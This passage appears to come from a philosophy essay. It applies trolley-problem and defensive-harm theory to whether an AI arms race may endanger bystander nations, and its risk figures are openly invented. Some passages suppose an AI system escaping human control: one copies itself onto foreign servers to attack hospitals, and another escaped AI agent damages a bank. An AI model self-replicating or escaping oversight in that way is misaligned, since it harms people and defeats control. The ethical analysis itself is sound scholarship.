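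Jonathan Quong draws a similar distinction and extends it to the man on the bridge. He thinks people have a rightful claim to the space they occupy as well as to their bodies, so a defender who needs that space uses something that belongs to the victim. Otsuka doubts that arriving first gives anyone such a claim. If two people are treading water after a shipwreck and a life preserver floats by, he thinks the one who grabs it should agree to toss a coin for it. Otsuka prefers to say that the man on the bridge has a right that others not impose on him. Andrew Ross (2015), in *On Killing Threats as a Means*, doubts the distinction itself and argues that there is no reason to think exploitative killing is generally worse.

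Otsuka's view seems the more consistent one to me as far as the cases go, though many people will find it too demanding.

The disagreement hardly affects the Belizeans, because these philosophers all agree that you may not push the man off the bridge to save yourself alone.

Otsuka's view would matter if a danger came from Belize and nobody there was responsible for it. Suppose a runaway AI system copies itself onto servers in Belize City without anyone in Belize knowing, and starts attacking American hospitals from there. The United States can stop it only by destroying Belize's power grid, which will kill patients on ventilators. The patients are like the person trapped inside the trolley, and on Otsuka's view they have the same protection as patients anywhere else. The American government could still argue that many more people will die if it does nothing, but not that the patients lost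 their rights because the servers were in their country.

### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Many philosophers think it is easier to justify harming someone as a side effect than as a means. The traditional version of this idea is the doctrine of double effect. Roughly, it permits an act with a bad result if the good result is large enough in proportion and the agent does not intend the bad result as a means to the good one. The standard example involves two bomber pilots fighting a just war. One bombs an arms factory, foreseeing that the explosion will kill children in a hospital next door. The other bombs a children's hospital to terrorise the enemy into surrender. The doctrine permits only the first bombing, even if both kill the same number of children.

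One explanation is that the terror bomber uses the children as a means, since his plan requires their deaths, whereas the pilot who bombs the factory would be glad to find the hospital empty. By the same reasoning, a government that raced to build AI would do something less bad than one that killed Belizeans to frighten China.

Thomson rejects the doctrine of double effect. She imagines a pilot asking whether he may drop his bombs and being told that it depends on his intentions. She finds this absurd, because he needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war, and he can't learn about them by examining his intentions. For her, a bad intention shows that a person is at fault but doesn't settle whether he may do the thing. She also doubts that killing someone who is in the way is more respectful than using him, since the killer behaves as if the victim were not there. If a subway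 train is coming towards you, you might save yourself by pulling another workman out of an alcove and taking his place, by crushing him as you force your way in, or by shoving a workman in front of the train to stop it. She sees no moral difference between the three.

Those who keep the distinction can rely on how the harm comes about instead of on what the agent intends. McMahan compares several cases in which Murderer is about to kill Victim and an innocent person, Shield, is nearby. If Shield is standing behind Murderer, the shot that saves Victim will pass through Murderer and kill her as well. If she is standing in front, the bullet must go through her to reach Murderer, and killing her seems harder to justify. It seems harder still to justify if Victim's gun is so weak that he must first shoot Shield to get her out of the way. The worst case is the one in which Victim kills Shield with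 a knife and hides behind her body.

Racing is closer to the mild end of this range than to the knife case. But McMahan thinks that even when Shield is standing behind Murderer, an impartial third party may not shoot, because Shield isn't liable and Victim's life is not a much greater good than Shield's. Victim himself could shoot only if he had a special permission to favour his own life. So a racing state can answer the charge of using people by calling the danger to Belize a side effect, but it still has to justify the danger.

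A race could also lead companies or states to use bystanders. A company might release an untested system in a small country first, to see how it fails before selling it at home. Or a state might put its datacentres in neutral countries so that a rival's missiles would land there. Thomson classes grabbing a bystander to shield yourself from gunfire as both substitution and use. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to build abroad, and nothing suggests that anyone chose Abu Dhabi as a shield. If a government did choose a site to draw missiles away from home, it could not call the deaths there a side effect.

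The bomber cases raise a further difficulty, because most people think the pilot may bomb the factory even though the children are bystanders. Thomson notices that bombing it closely resembles blowing up the trolley with a bystander beside the track, which she thinks is wrong. She explains the difference by saying that there is a war on, which at least partly means that the long-range stakes are higher than one life for one. She then sets war aside as too hard. Advocates of racing might say that competition with China is like a war, and they may be right about the stakes. But then the size of the stakes justifies the risk, and the threat to the defending state adds little to the justification.

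### Does racing redirect a danger or add a second one?

Most people think that an engineer may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one workman, even though the workman is a bystander. A defending state such as the United States could argue similarly that China's AI already endangers the world and that American racing only changes where the danger falls.

In Thomson's version with one person on each track, turning the trolley is wrong, so redirecting a danger is not enough to justify killing. Saving more people isn't enough either, since you may not kill the neighbours' baby to feed five starving people. The usual explanation of why Engineer may act is that the trolley is already going to kill people, and she makes the same danger kill fewer without creating a new one. Otsuka claims that killing a bystander in self-defence is wrong at least when the defender starts a lethal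 chain of events, and he does not extend the claim to a defender who redirects one.

Thomson thinks a good explanation must also show why the numbers matter, which appealing to redirection does not do. She has suggested that six people could decide, before any of them knew where they would be standing, that someone should turn the trolley whenever it threatened five of them and could go towards the sixth. If each is equally likely to be the sixth, the policy cuts each person's chance of dying in such an accident from five in six to one in six, so all six have reason to agree to it.

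Getting Belize to agree to American racing on these grounds would be harder, because Belize already knows its position and knows it will not win the race. It could still have reason to agree if racing made Belizeans safer, as Aschenbrenner's argument for a comfortable American lead implies.

But racing does not seem to redirect anything, at least where the danger is loss of control. A Chinese system that escaped human control would threaten Belizeans and Americans alike, and an American system would add a second threat without diverting the first. We can see this by applying Thomson's vanishing trick to the threat. If the villain had never sent the trolley, Engineer's switch would be harmless to the workman. But if the Chinese project vanished, an advanced American system would still be dangerous to Belize, although Washington would have less reason to hurry. And if American racing has encouraged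 China to race, the United States is also partly responsible for the Chinese threat.

The danger of domination is less clear-cut. An American lead might remove the threat of Chinese domination from Americans and place a similar threat over the Chinese, most of whom have done nothing to make themselves liable. Ordinary Chinese citizens would then be in the workman's position. Belizeans would face possible domination by the United States instead of China. They might well prefer that, and if so, racing would give them some benefit to weigh against the added risk of losing control of AI.

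The defending state has a better reply, which is that the second trolley might stop the first. If the United States got far enough ahead, it might persuade or compel China to halt its programme, or build AI that could contain a runaway Chinese system. This is like driving a truck into the runaway trolley, knowing that the truck may skid into a crowd. The driver might be right to do that, but he would be creating a new danger to remove an old one, so he couldn't justify it merely by pointing out that people accept what Engineer does. He would need good reason to think that the truck would hit the trolley and endanger far fewer people than it saved.

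Sabotage is easier to justify on this point, because a state that corrupts a rival's training run attacks the danger directly without building another dangerous AI. But the sabotage may start a war, which would also be a new danger.

### When a country stops being a bystander

Thomson holds that people with no causal part in a threat are clearly bystanders and people with a substantial part clearly aren't, but she leaves open whether people with a minimal part are. She also points out that a person is a bystander relative to a particular situation. This matters in an AI race because the same country may supply one competitor and have nothing to do with the other.

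The Stanford Encyclopedia uses a case called Arrows to discuss suppliers. Andy is shooting poisoned arrows at Victim. Annabel makes the arrows, and Annika dips them in poison and hands them to Andy. Victim can save herself only by shooting Annika or Annabel. Some philosophers hold that only the person who poses the threat directly is liable to be killed, but most people find it hard to believe that Annika is not liable. Philosophers who defend this view often make an exception for people working together.

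As a chipmaker, Taiwan is partly in Annabel's position. If an American project poses an unjust threat to Belize, the officials and executives who knowingly supply the project have some part in the threat. But this does not excuse the United States for endangering Taiwan. The United States says it is resisting a threat from China, and chips sold to American companies do not contribute to that threat. Selling chips to Chinese companies would, so the United States has itself contributed to the threat by letting Nvidia do that.

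Responsibility also depends on what a supplier could have known. Annika knows what the poison is for. In another case, a terrorist has rigged a man's phone so that his next call will set off a bomb. The call causes a death, but Otsuka and McMahan both deny that the man is responsible for the threat, because he had no reason to suspect it. Someone who sold a field for a datacentre ten years ago is in a similar position. After so many public warnings, a chip executive in 2026 does have reason to suspect a threat, though he might reply that experts disagree about the danger and that most of his chips do harmless work.

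Hosting a datacentre involves a country more directly than selling land does, especially if its government negotiated the deal and can set conditions on what runs there. But the project might have gone ahead without that datacentre. The Encyclopedia describes a case from Saba Bazargan in which a bank robber's lookout falls asleep and contributes nothing, and a passer-by can save a hostage only by shooting the lookout. Bazargan thinks the lookout is liable because he joined the robbery intending to do his part. By the same reasoning, an ally that joined a reckless project could share liability for it even if its help turned out to be useless.

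None of this carries over easily from a government to its people. A country contains executives who signed contracts and ministers who approved them, along with children, prisoners and people who voted for someone else. The Encyclopedia describes an attacker drowning a victim in a bath while 110 helpers each pour in one litre of water. It seems plausible that the victim may kill a helper to escape, so small contributions don't always excuse people, and a taxpayer might worry about his share. But a four-year-old in Taipei has contributed nothing. A runaway AI or a nuclear war would kill her together with the chip executives, so the supplier's liability could justify only a small part of the harm.

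A country could also lose its standing as an innocent bystander by doing nothing. Frowe holds that bystanders can never be liable, because they have no causal part in the threat. *Material contribution, responsibility, and liability*, a reply to her book, argues that some of them can. In its example, a heavy cart is rolling downhill towards Vicky. Abel, who had nothing to do with starting it, is having a picnic on the hillside. He knows that pressing a button beside him will raise a fence and save her, but he doesn't press it. He is then partly responsible for the threat continuing. If saving Vicky later requires a much greater sacrifice from somebody, it is fairer for Abel to bear it, because pressing the button would have taken almost no effort.

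The more Abel is to blame, the more harm he is liable to bear. Someone who merely wants to finish his lunch is liable to less than someone who hopes that Vicky will die. The paper suggests that a very culpable bystander could be liable to be killed, particularly if twenty lives were at stake, but that this will seldom happen because real bystanders are rarely so sure of the facts and usually have to give something up to help. Other philosophers set a lower limit. Adil Haque thinks that a person who fails in a duty to rescue is liable to bear only the burden he should have accepted to carry out the rescue.

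Abel's neighbour Alice cannot reach Vicky because of a fence, so she isn't liable to be harmed. Belize is like Alice, since it has no means of stopping either superpower. Perhaps it ought to vote for a sensible treaty at the United Nations, but its vote alone would not stop them. Taiwan comes closer to having such a means, because it could refuse to export chips. But doing so would wreck its economy and might end American protection against China, and morality rarely demands so much. A rich country that hosts datacentres and could insist on safety inspections with only some diplomatic awkwardness would have a weaker claim not to be liable.

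A country that fails to stop a danger is accountable to the people in danger. If Taiwan wrongly allowed an American project to go ahead, Belizeans might have a complaint against Taiwan. But the Americans could hardly argue that the Taiwanese must accept the results because they should have stopped the project.

### What could still justify endangering Belize

If the Belizeans are true bystanders, a defending state could appeal to an agent-relative prerogative to favour its own people. Quong thinks that individuals have such a permission, which might let Victim shoot when Shield is standing behind Murderer. Thomson disagrees, objecting that if I may kill to save people merely because I love them, nobody has that permission to save a person whom no one loves.

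Otherwise the state needs a lesser-evil justification, which has to work for people who don't care which side wins. In Trolley it makes no difference whether Engineer knows the five, because any stranger at the switch could give the same reason for turning it. So one can ask whether a government with no stake in the rivalry, say Uruguay's, would choose American racing if it could decide and counted Belizean lives like any others. If the invented figures used earlier for Belize held everywhere, Uruguay would refuse unless racing made something much worse, such as a lasting tyranny over most of the world, a good deal less likely.

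## Does it matter that the harm is a risk and not a certainty?

In nearly all of these cases, the act is certain to kill the bystander. If you run across the narrow bridge, the man on it falls, and if Engineer turns the trolley, it kills the workman. American racing, by contrast, would probably kill nobody in Belize. On the invented figures used earlier, it would raise the chance of harm there from 3% to 5%, so it would most likely make no difference to any Belizean. An advocate of racing could say that we can learn little from verdicts about killing bystanders when we judge an act that will probably leave them unharmed.

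Readers of philosophers' cases usually know everything that will happen, but people who have to act rarely know that much. In Day's End, another of Thomson's cases, a man comes home at nine every evening and turns on the light in his hall. Tonight, through an extraordinary series of coincidences, the switch will cause a flash of lightning in the house next door and kill his neighbour. Relative to the facts, he may not touch the switch, because someone who knew what would happen would have to leave it alone, but relative to his evidence, he may. *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm* (Burri 2020) uses Derek Parfit's definition, on which an act is permissible relative to the evidence if it would be permissible supposing that what the evidence gives us decisive reason to believe were true.

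Most of the debate about defensive harm concerns what is permissible relative to the facts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges. A government deciding whether to race doesn't know the facts, so it can only ask what is permissible relative to its evidence. But whether the Belizeans live or die will depend on the facts.

### Three views of risk

The simplest view is that a risk counts as the harm multiplied by its probability. Utilitarians think this way, and so do regulators when they weigh a power station's expected costs against its expected benefits. On this view, raising the risk of death by two percentage points for each of 400,000 Belizeans counts as 8,000 deaths. The view explains why you may drive to the shops but not through a crowd. Its weakness is that it adds up small chances of harm across many people, whether or not any of them has a complaint.

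Another view is that imposing a risk can itself infringe a right, even if no harm follows. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a revolver with six chambers, holds it to the head of his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger for fun. The gun doesn't fire, and she never finds out. Most people would say he wronged her. Helen Frowe, in work published in 2022, holds that exposing people to a risk of serious harm for no reason wrongs them. She adds that someone driving to murder his wife wrongs the pedestrians he endangers on the way, however carefully he drives. But almost everything we do puts somebody at some risk, so a right against all risk would forbid us to turn on the lights. Frowe avoids this by allowing even a trivial benefit to justify a tiny risk.

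Thomson thinks the outcome determines whether a right has been infringed. She holds that a person who falls towards you down a well violates your right not to be killed if and only if she kills you. By the same reasoning, the man with the revolver behaved vilely but did not infringe his neighbour's right not to be killed, and if the AI race ends well, the racers will not have infringed any Belizean's right either. Even on this view, a government that might be about to infringe the rights of everyone in Belize has a strong reason to stop, because it cannot know the outcome in advance.

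The three views differ most about whether Belize could still complain if the United States raced and nothing went wrong. It could only if imposing the risk was itself a wrong. Imposing the risk does seem to be a wrong in the revolver case, where the man had no good enough reason for it. Whether the same is true of racing depends on whether the United States had a good enough reason.

### Conscientious Driver

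Philosophers thinking about risk most often use the case Conscientious Driver, in which a pedestrian can save himself from a careful driver's runaway car only by blowing it up with her inside. McMahan thinks she is liable because she chose to drive, knowing that this carried a tiny risk of killing someone. Since either she or the pedestrian must die, he thinks it is fairer for the person who took the risk to bear the loss. Driving was permissible relative to her evidence, but she is still liable because it was impermissible relative to the facts. The man in Day's End is not liable, since he had no reason to suspect that his light switch was dangerous.

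Many philosophers think this is harsh on the driver. Seth Lazar objects that taking a foreseeable risk and having freakishly bad luck is not enough to make someone lose her right not to be killed. He also points out that the pedestrian could have foreseen that a car might hit him when he went for a walk by the road, so perhaps they should toss a coin to decide who survives.

Jonathan Quong replies to McMahan that the driver threatens no right. Careful driving is a justified practice because its risks do not fall mainly on some groups, the harms are a side effect, and the benefits to everyone are large compared with the very small chance of an accident. Even people without cars take buses and buy food that came by truck. Since the practice is justified, it shapes people's rights, and the pedestrian's rights do not rule it out.

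Frowe objects that Quong counts only the risk of the particular journey, so a driver on an icy road can't defend herself by saying that driving is usually safe, yet he counts the benefits of all careful driving, including food deliveries. Frowe thinks the good that a particular act might do has to justify its risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that turning on the lights in an operating theatre will give somebody moderate burns. A surgeon may turn them on to save a patient's life, but that doesn't permit someone else to impose such a risk to light his hall. Similarly, a driver going to the cinema has no better excuse than a horse rider or hunter who imposes the same 1 in 100,000 risk for an equally pleasant afternoon, because her trip doesn't provide the benefits of bus services or parcel deliveries.

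Frowe argues instead that we may impose many ordinary risks for our own benefit only if we are willing to bear at least their foreseeable costs. If Bobby's brakes fail and he crashes into Alice's fence, he should pay for the damage, even though he wasn't careless and Alice can't demand that he never drive. Similarly, the pedestrian has no right that the driver stay at home, but he still has a right that she not kill him, so he may defend himself and she may not fight back.

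Burri criticises McMahan's argument from fairness with two examples. In the first, everybody in a society has the same opportunities and drives about as much as everyone else. One evening a driver's car veers towards a pedestrian who drives just as often on other days. The pedestrian can't convincingly say that the driver gambled and should bear the harm, because he has made the same gamble many times and been luckier. In the second, the driver has a disability that makes walking painful, and the pedestrian loves to cycle. The driver can only have as good a life as the pedestrian by driving, so it seems unfair to make her bear all the burdens of it.

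Burri concludes that responsibility for a risk makes someone liable only under demanding conditions. People must have equal opportunities, they must be able to avoid the gamble without much loss, and everyone must know who will bear the costs. There must also be an independent moral reason to put the costs on those who take the risks, and the risks must not be reciprocal. These conditions rarely hold in practice, so she suspects that people are liable because they are at fault.

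### Is racing like careful driving?

A government could use Quong's argument to say that developing AI is a practice with large benefits for everyone, which shapes the rights of bystander nations as driving shapes the rights of pedestrians. Two of his conditions might hold, since losing control of a superintelligence would endanger Americans and Belizeans alike, and the danger would be a side effect in both countries.

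The comparison to careful driving fails because a state that is racing is, by definition, moving faster than it would otherwise think safe. Racing is more like speeding. Speeding is sometimes justified, as with an ambulance, but people accept the danger from ambulances partly because anyone may need one. Belizeans bear the risk of the race, while the people it is meant to protect live in another country.

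The benefits are less equal too. Belize may well gain from AI, as its prime minister hopes, but it could gain most of the same benefits if AI came a few years later. Racing adds speed, and perhaps an American lead. Frowe's objection to Quong applies here, because a state may not weigh the risks of racing against the benefits of AI in general. If her principle is right, it also helps advocates of racing, who don't need to show that racing is a beneficial practice as long as this particular race is likely enough to prevent something terrible, such as Chinese domination of Belize and everyone else.

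Burri's point about reciprocity strongly supports Belize's complaint. Most pedestrians are also drivers or passengers, so over a lifetime they impose risks much like those they face. China and the United States are in a roughly similar position towards each other. Belize builds no advanced AI and imposes no such risk on either country, so it can object to the risk they impose on it without hypocrisy.

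A racing state could excuse itself by comparison with Burri's disabled driver, who had no good alternative, only if racing were permissible. Burri holds that when an activity is impermissible, the permissible alternatives always count as reasonable, even if they leave the agent clearly worse off. So the state would first have to show that it may race, which is the question at issue. Her condition of equal opportunity also fails, but this hardly helps the United States. She allows that it can be fairer to burden the better-off party simply because this makes the parties' opportunities more equal, and Americans are much richer than Belizeans.

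Frowe's requirement suggests that the racers could instead make racing acceptable by promising to compensate for the harm it causes. A fund could pay for damage to a hospital or a bank in Belize City if an escaped AI agent caused it. Gregory Keating, a legal theorist whose book Sandy Steel discusses, bases duties to compensate on a similar principle of fairness that aligns the burdens of risky activities with their benefits. But Frowe's model permits a risk only if enough of the people exposed to it can avoid bearing its full burden, by defending themselves or by claiming compensation later. Belize can't defend itself against a superintelligence, and compensation would be impossible if everyone were dead.

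Frowe applies her model mainly to people who take risks for their own benefit. She suggests that it may not cover people, such as paramedics, whom other members of the moral community have appointed to help carry out shared duties. A defending state may well see itself as protecting the free world, but Belize, which would share the danger, has not appointed it to do so.

### A chance that everyone dies

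About 6.5 billion people live outside the United States and China. Not all of them are clearly bystanders, but suppose for simplicity that they are. If racing adds a 1% chance that all of them will die, the expected toll is 65 million:

0.01 × 6,500,000,000 = 65,000,000

A state that killed 65 million people for certain would have the same expected toll as one that took a 1% chance of killing 6.5 billion. Most people would find the certain killing much worse, and those who judge harm by multiplying it by its probability need to explain why. One explanation is that the two cases distribute the risk differently. The 1% chance singles nobody out, but if the state knew who the 65 million were, it would be sacrificing them to protect itself while everybody else outside the two powers faced no danger.

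Comparing shared and independent risks removes this difference. If racing released a chemical that gave each of the 6.5 billion a separate 1% chance of dying, each person's risk would be the same as before. But the number of deaths would almost certainly be within 30,000 of 65 million, whereas with a shared risk it would be either zero or 6.5 billion. Philosophers of defensive harm mostly consider one victim or a handful, so their cases don't show which kind of risk is easier to justify.

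If imposing a risk infringes a right, the shared and independent risks look equally bad, since each person bears a 1% chance of death either way. If a right is infringed only when the harm occurs, the independent risk is sure to infringe the rights of 65 million people, while the shared risk has a 99% chance of infringing nobody's. That makes the shared risk look better, and in one respect it is, because a government that runs it can sincerely hope that no one will die, unlike a government that releases the chemical.

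In other respects the shared risk is worse. The chemical would kill about 4,000 Belizeans and leave some 396,000 to mourn them, claim compensation and hold somebody to account. If the shared risk came about, all of Belize's families and institutions would disappear, and the later generations who might have lived there would never be born. A lesser-evil justification is easier to accept when the victims or their families can claim compensation. Here nobody would be left to claim it, or to pay it if the Americans died too, so the racers would have to offer whatever they owed in advance.

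A shared risk is also harder to learn from. When a drug harms some of its users, doctors notice and withdraw it before it reaches the rest. A danger that falls on everybody at once may give no such warning, so a decade without a disaster would be weak evidence that the danger had been small. The risk also accumulates. If racing added a separate 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance would be nearly 10% over ten years and nearly 40% over fifty. A government that defended each year's racing on the grounds that 1% is small would be ignoring the cumulative risk to the same Belizeans.

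Racing probably won't hurt anybody, which gives the racing state a real but limited defence. The state is not in the position of someone who pushes a man off a bridge, but the Belizeans can still have a complaint before they start dying.

### What to do when nobody knows the odds

A state has to decide how much risk to bystander nations is proportionate to the good it hopes to do, without knowing how large either is. Tomlin (2019), in *Subjective proportionality*, argues that the natural answer, comparing expected harm with expected good, is flawed.

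An example, not Tomlin's, shows one way that simply summing expected harms and benefits can mislead. Suppose there is a 10% chance that China's leaders plan to subjugate the world and that American racing would stop them, and a 90% chance that they have no such plan and racing would only endanger Belize. If preventing subjugation is valuable enough, the sum favours racing, even though the Belizeans would most likely be endangered for nothing. This isn't obviously wrong, since a town may sensibly build a flood wall that will probably never hold back a flood. But the town pays for its own wall, and the simple sum leaves out who bears the burden. It could also include benefits that don't seem to justify endangering bystanders at all, such as profits for American companies.

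Replacing the sum with a threshold, so that a state may race as long as the risk to other countries stays below some figure such as 1%, would ignore the stakes. It would treat a 0.9% chance of killing everyone in Belize the same as a 0.9% chance of a power cut there. *In Dubious Battle* (Lazar 2018) considers threshold views about killing under uncertainty and rejects them in favour of a broader approach based on decision theory.

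Either method needs a probability, and estimates of the danger from AI differ by orders of magnitude, partly because there may be no single correct figure. Burri gives the example of an experienced owner walking a gentle dog. We could estimate the risk to passers-by from all experienced owners who walked gentle dogs in 2018, or from those who did so between 2008 and 2018, and get different answers, with neither group being uniquely right. Superintelligence is much harder to place. The risk looks small if we group it with other new technologies, none of which has killed everybody, and large if we group it with the arrival of a more intelligent species.

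A state could average the estimates, but the result depends heavily on how it does so. Suppose half its advisers put the added risk of killing everyone in bystander nations at 10% and the other half at 0.01%. The ordinary average is about 5%. Some forecasters prefer to average on a logarithmic scale, which gives about 0.3%. With the ordinary average, the pessimists' estimate largely determines the result unless the state is very confident that they are wrong. If it gave them only a one-in-ten chance of being right, the average would still be about 1%. For the average to fall below 0.1%, the state would have to be more than 99% sure that the optimists were right.

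This seems the right way to treat people one is about to endanger, but anyone can raise the average by naming an extreme figure. The state therefore has to judge which advisers to take seriously, and it may be tempted to choose those who agree with it. It should at least apply the same method to the threat from its rival. If it averages every forecast of Chinese domination but accepts only the most reassuring forecast about its own AI, it has not found out which actions its evidence justifies.

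Burri's account of foreseeable risk offers some help without requiring a probability estimate. She counts an activity as foreseeably risky if we may do it only while taking certain precautions, and we often know which precautions to take without knowing the odds. If people who experiment with chemicals keep starting fires in their back gardens, their neighbours can insist on safety measures without calculating the chance of a fire. Similarly, advisers who disagree by a factor of a thousand about the danger from AI might still agree that a company should test a system before releasing it and be able to shut it down.

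One of these precautions is to learn more about the risk. If six months of safety research could show whether the risk to Belize is closer to 10% or 0.01%, a state would need a very good reason to skip it. The state might say that its rival would use those six months to pull ahead. That may be true, but the state would be relying on its estimate of the rival's threat, which is about as uncertain as its estimate of the danger to Belize.

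## How much risk to other countries would be proportionate?

A government with an honest estimate of the danger that racing adds for bystander nations would still need to know how much danger is too much. In the ethics of defence, this is a question of proportionality, the limit on how much harm a defender may do for the sake of a given good. Philosophers usually discuss proportionality in cases with one attacker and a few victims, so it needs some adapting to apply to billions of people.

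In *Proportionate Defense*, McMahan says we judge necessity by comparing a defensive act with other ways of averting the same threat, and proportionality by comparing it with doing nothing. A defender whose act is unnecessary should take the better option, but one whose only effective act is disproportionate must submit. Much of Aschenbrenner's argument, such as his pessimism about treaties, is about necessity. Even if he is right that only racing would stop China from getting ahead, the United States would have to accept a Chinese lead if racing posed a disproportionate risk to other countries.

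### Andy and Billy

In Grenade, a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andy attacks Victor, who can defend himself by throwing a grenade that will harm both Andy and an innocent bystander, Billy. Adding the two harms and comparing the total with the threat to Victor would be a mistake, because Andy is liable to some harm and Billy to none.

Narrow proportionality limits the harm Victor may do to Andy, the attacker. Victor couldn't set fire to Andy to avoid a slap, but the limit still allows a lot of harm. McMahan thinks a defender may kill someone to stop him from culpably torturing a victim, even though death is worse than the torture. Wide proportionality limits the harm to Billy, the bystander. McMahan thinks the good must be substantially greater than this harm, so Victor may not kill Billy to save himself from torture.

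In an AI race, China's leaders might be in Andy's position, and the Belizeans are in Billy's. A runaway AI system or a nuclear war would kill so many more people like Billy than like Andy that narrow proportionality hardly affects the result. A few people are in between. McMahan describes someone who is partly responsible for a threat and is liable to some harm, but less than it would take to avert the threat. The defender then needs a liability justification for the harm up to that amount and a lesser-evil justification for the rest. A chip executive who knowingly supplied a reckless project might be in that position.

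Billy's protection is so much stronger because he still has his right not to be killed, and McMahan thinks the reason not to kill an innocent person is generally stronger than the reason to save one. If the good had to be only slightly greater than the harm, Victor would be allowed to kill Billy to save his own life and a stranger's finger. Thomas Hurka reports in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008) that some just war theorists accept a rule like that for war, and would call a war proportionate if its total benefits were even slightly greater than its total harms.

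It is harder to say how much greater the good must be. McMahan (2016), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, suspects that philosophers have kept the original five people on the main track in Trolley because five is the smallest number that most readers will accept as enough to justify killing one. The engineer in that case only redirects an existing danger. If she had to set off a bomb that would destroy the trolley and kill a bystander, many people would want her to save more than five. McMahan concludes that these intuitions commit many people to requiring that a defender who creates a new threat save at least six people for each bystander killed, and he expects many of them to find that too strict.

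The figure of five is rough because it rests on a guess about why readers react as they do. Racing seems to add a danger instead of redirecting one, which suggests that six would be closer. The calculations below mostly use five, which slightly favors the racing state.

McMahan also says that defence against unjust aggression could clearly be disproportionate if it were very likely to escalate into a nuclear war that killed millions or billions of people in uninvolved countries. This bears directly on Belize, but he doesn't say how likely escalation must be to make the defence disproportionate.

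### A worked example

No philosopher appears to have worked out how much risk an AI race may impose, but McMahan's test for wide proportionality is easy to turn into a formula. Racing is proportionate only if:

(cut in the chance of domination × badness of domination relative to death × people protected) ≥ (required ratio × added risk × people in bystander nations)

The left side is the harm that racing is expected to prevent, measured in deaths. The right side is the number of bystanders it is expected to kill, multiplied by the ratio.

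All the figures that follow are invented, apart from the rough sizes of the populations. Suppose racing cuts the chance that China will dominate the United States by 20 percentage points, and that living under domination is 0.3 times as bad as dying. Racing protects 340 million Americans and endangers 6.5 billion people in bystander nations, and the required ratio is 5. Then:

0.20 × 0.3 × 340,000,000 = 20,400,000

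5 × 6,500,000,000 × added risk = 32,500,000,000 × added risk

Largest permitted added risk = 20,400,000 ÷ 32,500,000,000 ≈ 0.06%

That is about one chance in 1,600. In the earlier invented example, American racing added two percentage points of risk for Belize, which is more than thirty times as much.

The limit is so low mainly because the people at risk outnumber the people protected by about nineteen to one. Advocates of racing can object that this misdescribes the danger. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence could impose his will on other countries, and presumably Belize would be one of them. If racing protects everybody outside China, the number protected rises from 340 million to 6.84 billion:

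0.20 × 0.3 × 6,840,000,000 ÷ 32,500,000,000 ≈ 1.3%

The permitted risk is about twenty times higher if the racing state defends the world than if it defends itself, but even then two percentage points would be too much.

This gives the state a reason to say that it is racing for everyone. To support that claim, it would need evidence that China wanted to dominate countries like Belize and could do it, and that an American victory would leave them free. If racing cut the chance of Chinese domination by 20 percentage points but raised the chance of equally bad American domination by 10, people in bystander nations would gain only half as much protection, and the limit would fall to about 0.7%.

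### What the sum leaves out

The formula leaves out China's roughly 1.4 billion people. Most have done nothing to make themselves liable, and a runaway American system would also endanger them. Counting them among the people at risk lowers the first limit from about 0.06% to about 0.05%. Counting the possibility that they end up under American domination would lower it further.

The formula also leaves out future generations. Extinction would prevent them from existing, while a permanent tyranny would make their lives worse. Ethicists have long disputed whether to count people who might never be born. Someone who counts them will probably think extinction much worse than the formula implies, but will also think a lasting tyranny much worse than 0.3 of a death for each person now alive.

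The figure of 0.3 is very uncertain. McMahan says that we can sometimes judge proportionality surprisingly precisely when the harms on both sides are of the same kind, such as civilian deaths, but only roughly when we weigh deaths against the political freedom of a much larger number of people. Domination could mean anything from a puppet government to mass murder, and it might be worse for some countries than others. A superpower would lose a great deal of independence, whereas Belize has always had to live with a much stronger neighbour. If domination were as bad as death, the limit for protecting Americans alone would rise to about 0.2%.

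A further objection is that we shouldn't add up lesser harms in this way. With a ratio of 5 and domination counted as 0.3 of a death, a state could kill one Belizean for certain to spare 17 Americans from domination. Even if freedom is worth dying for, as some people think, the Belizean hasn't chosen to die for it, and it isn't his freedom. McMahan denies that anyone may inflict a greater harm on one innocent person to spare another a lesser one, and some philosophers think that adding more people with lesser harms makes no difference. We wouldn't kill someone to cure headaches, however many people had them. Domination is much worse than a headache, and a brutal occupation would kill people as well, so this objection doesn't show that the left side should be zero. It does suggest that the state should be cautious about adding up harms that are much less bad than death.

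Some benefits of racing shouldn't count when a government judges whether the risk to other countries is proportionate. McMahan imagines a man who murders his wealthy uncle for the inheritance. The fortune is good for the nephew, but no one thinks it helps to justify the killing. McMahan says that military advantage likewise has value only if it serves a justified aim, so it counts for nothing when the Nazis gain it. A government therefore can't count winning as a good in itself, but only the harm that winning would prevent or some other benefit that is good from everybody's point of view.

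Earlier medical progress might offset some of the harm to bystander nations. McMahan allows that the side effects of a just war, such as economic gains for civilians, can sometimes offset its harms to innocent people. Suppose racing brings new medicines a year sooner and saves 600,000 lives in bystander nations. This would offset an added risk of about 0.01% if saving one life were enough to make up for killing one, and less if more lives had to be saved for each one killed. Racing would have to speed up medicine enormously to offset much risk. Some people think superintelligence would do that, but most of them also think it might kill everyone.

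### When the same people gain and lose

A benefit-to-harm ratio of 5 makes sense in Trolley because the workman dies and five other people live. McMahan thinks a lower ratio may apply when the victims are also the beneficiaries, and that a benefit equal to the harm could then be enough. In his example, a war costs some civilians money, but other military action by the same side brings those same civilians economic gains.

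A surgeon doesn't have to save five patients to justify an operation that might kill one, because the patient who runs the risk is also the one the surgeon hopes to cure. Belizeans would be partly in that patient's position if racing both endangered them and protected them from domination. On the invented figures, that protection would be worth 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 of a death to each Belizean, so an added risk of death of up to 6% would leave them no worse off on balance.

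| People protected | Ratio | Largest permitted added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 340 million Americans | 6 | 0.05% |
| 340 million Americans | 5 | 0.06% |
| 340 million Americans | 1 | 0.3% |
| 6.84 billion Americans and bystanders | 5 | 1.3% |
| 6.84 billion Americans and bystanders | 1 | 6.3% |

The highest limit in the table is over a hundred times the lowest, even though racing cuts the chance of domination by the same amount in every row. To justify a double-digit added risk, one would have to use the assumptions in the last row and also treat domination as far worse than 0.3 of a death.

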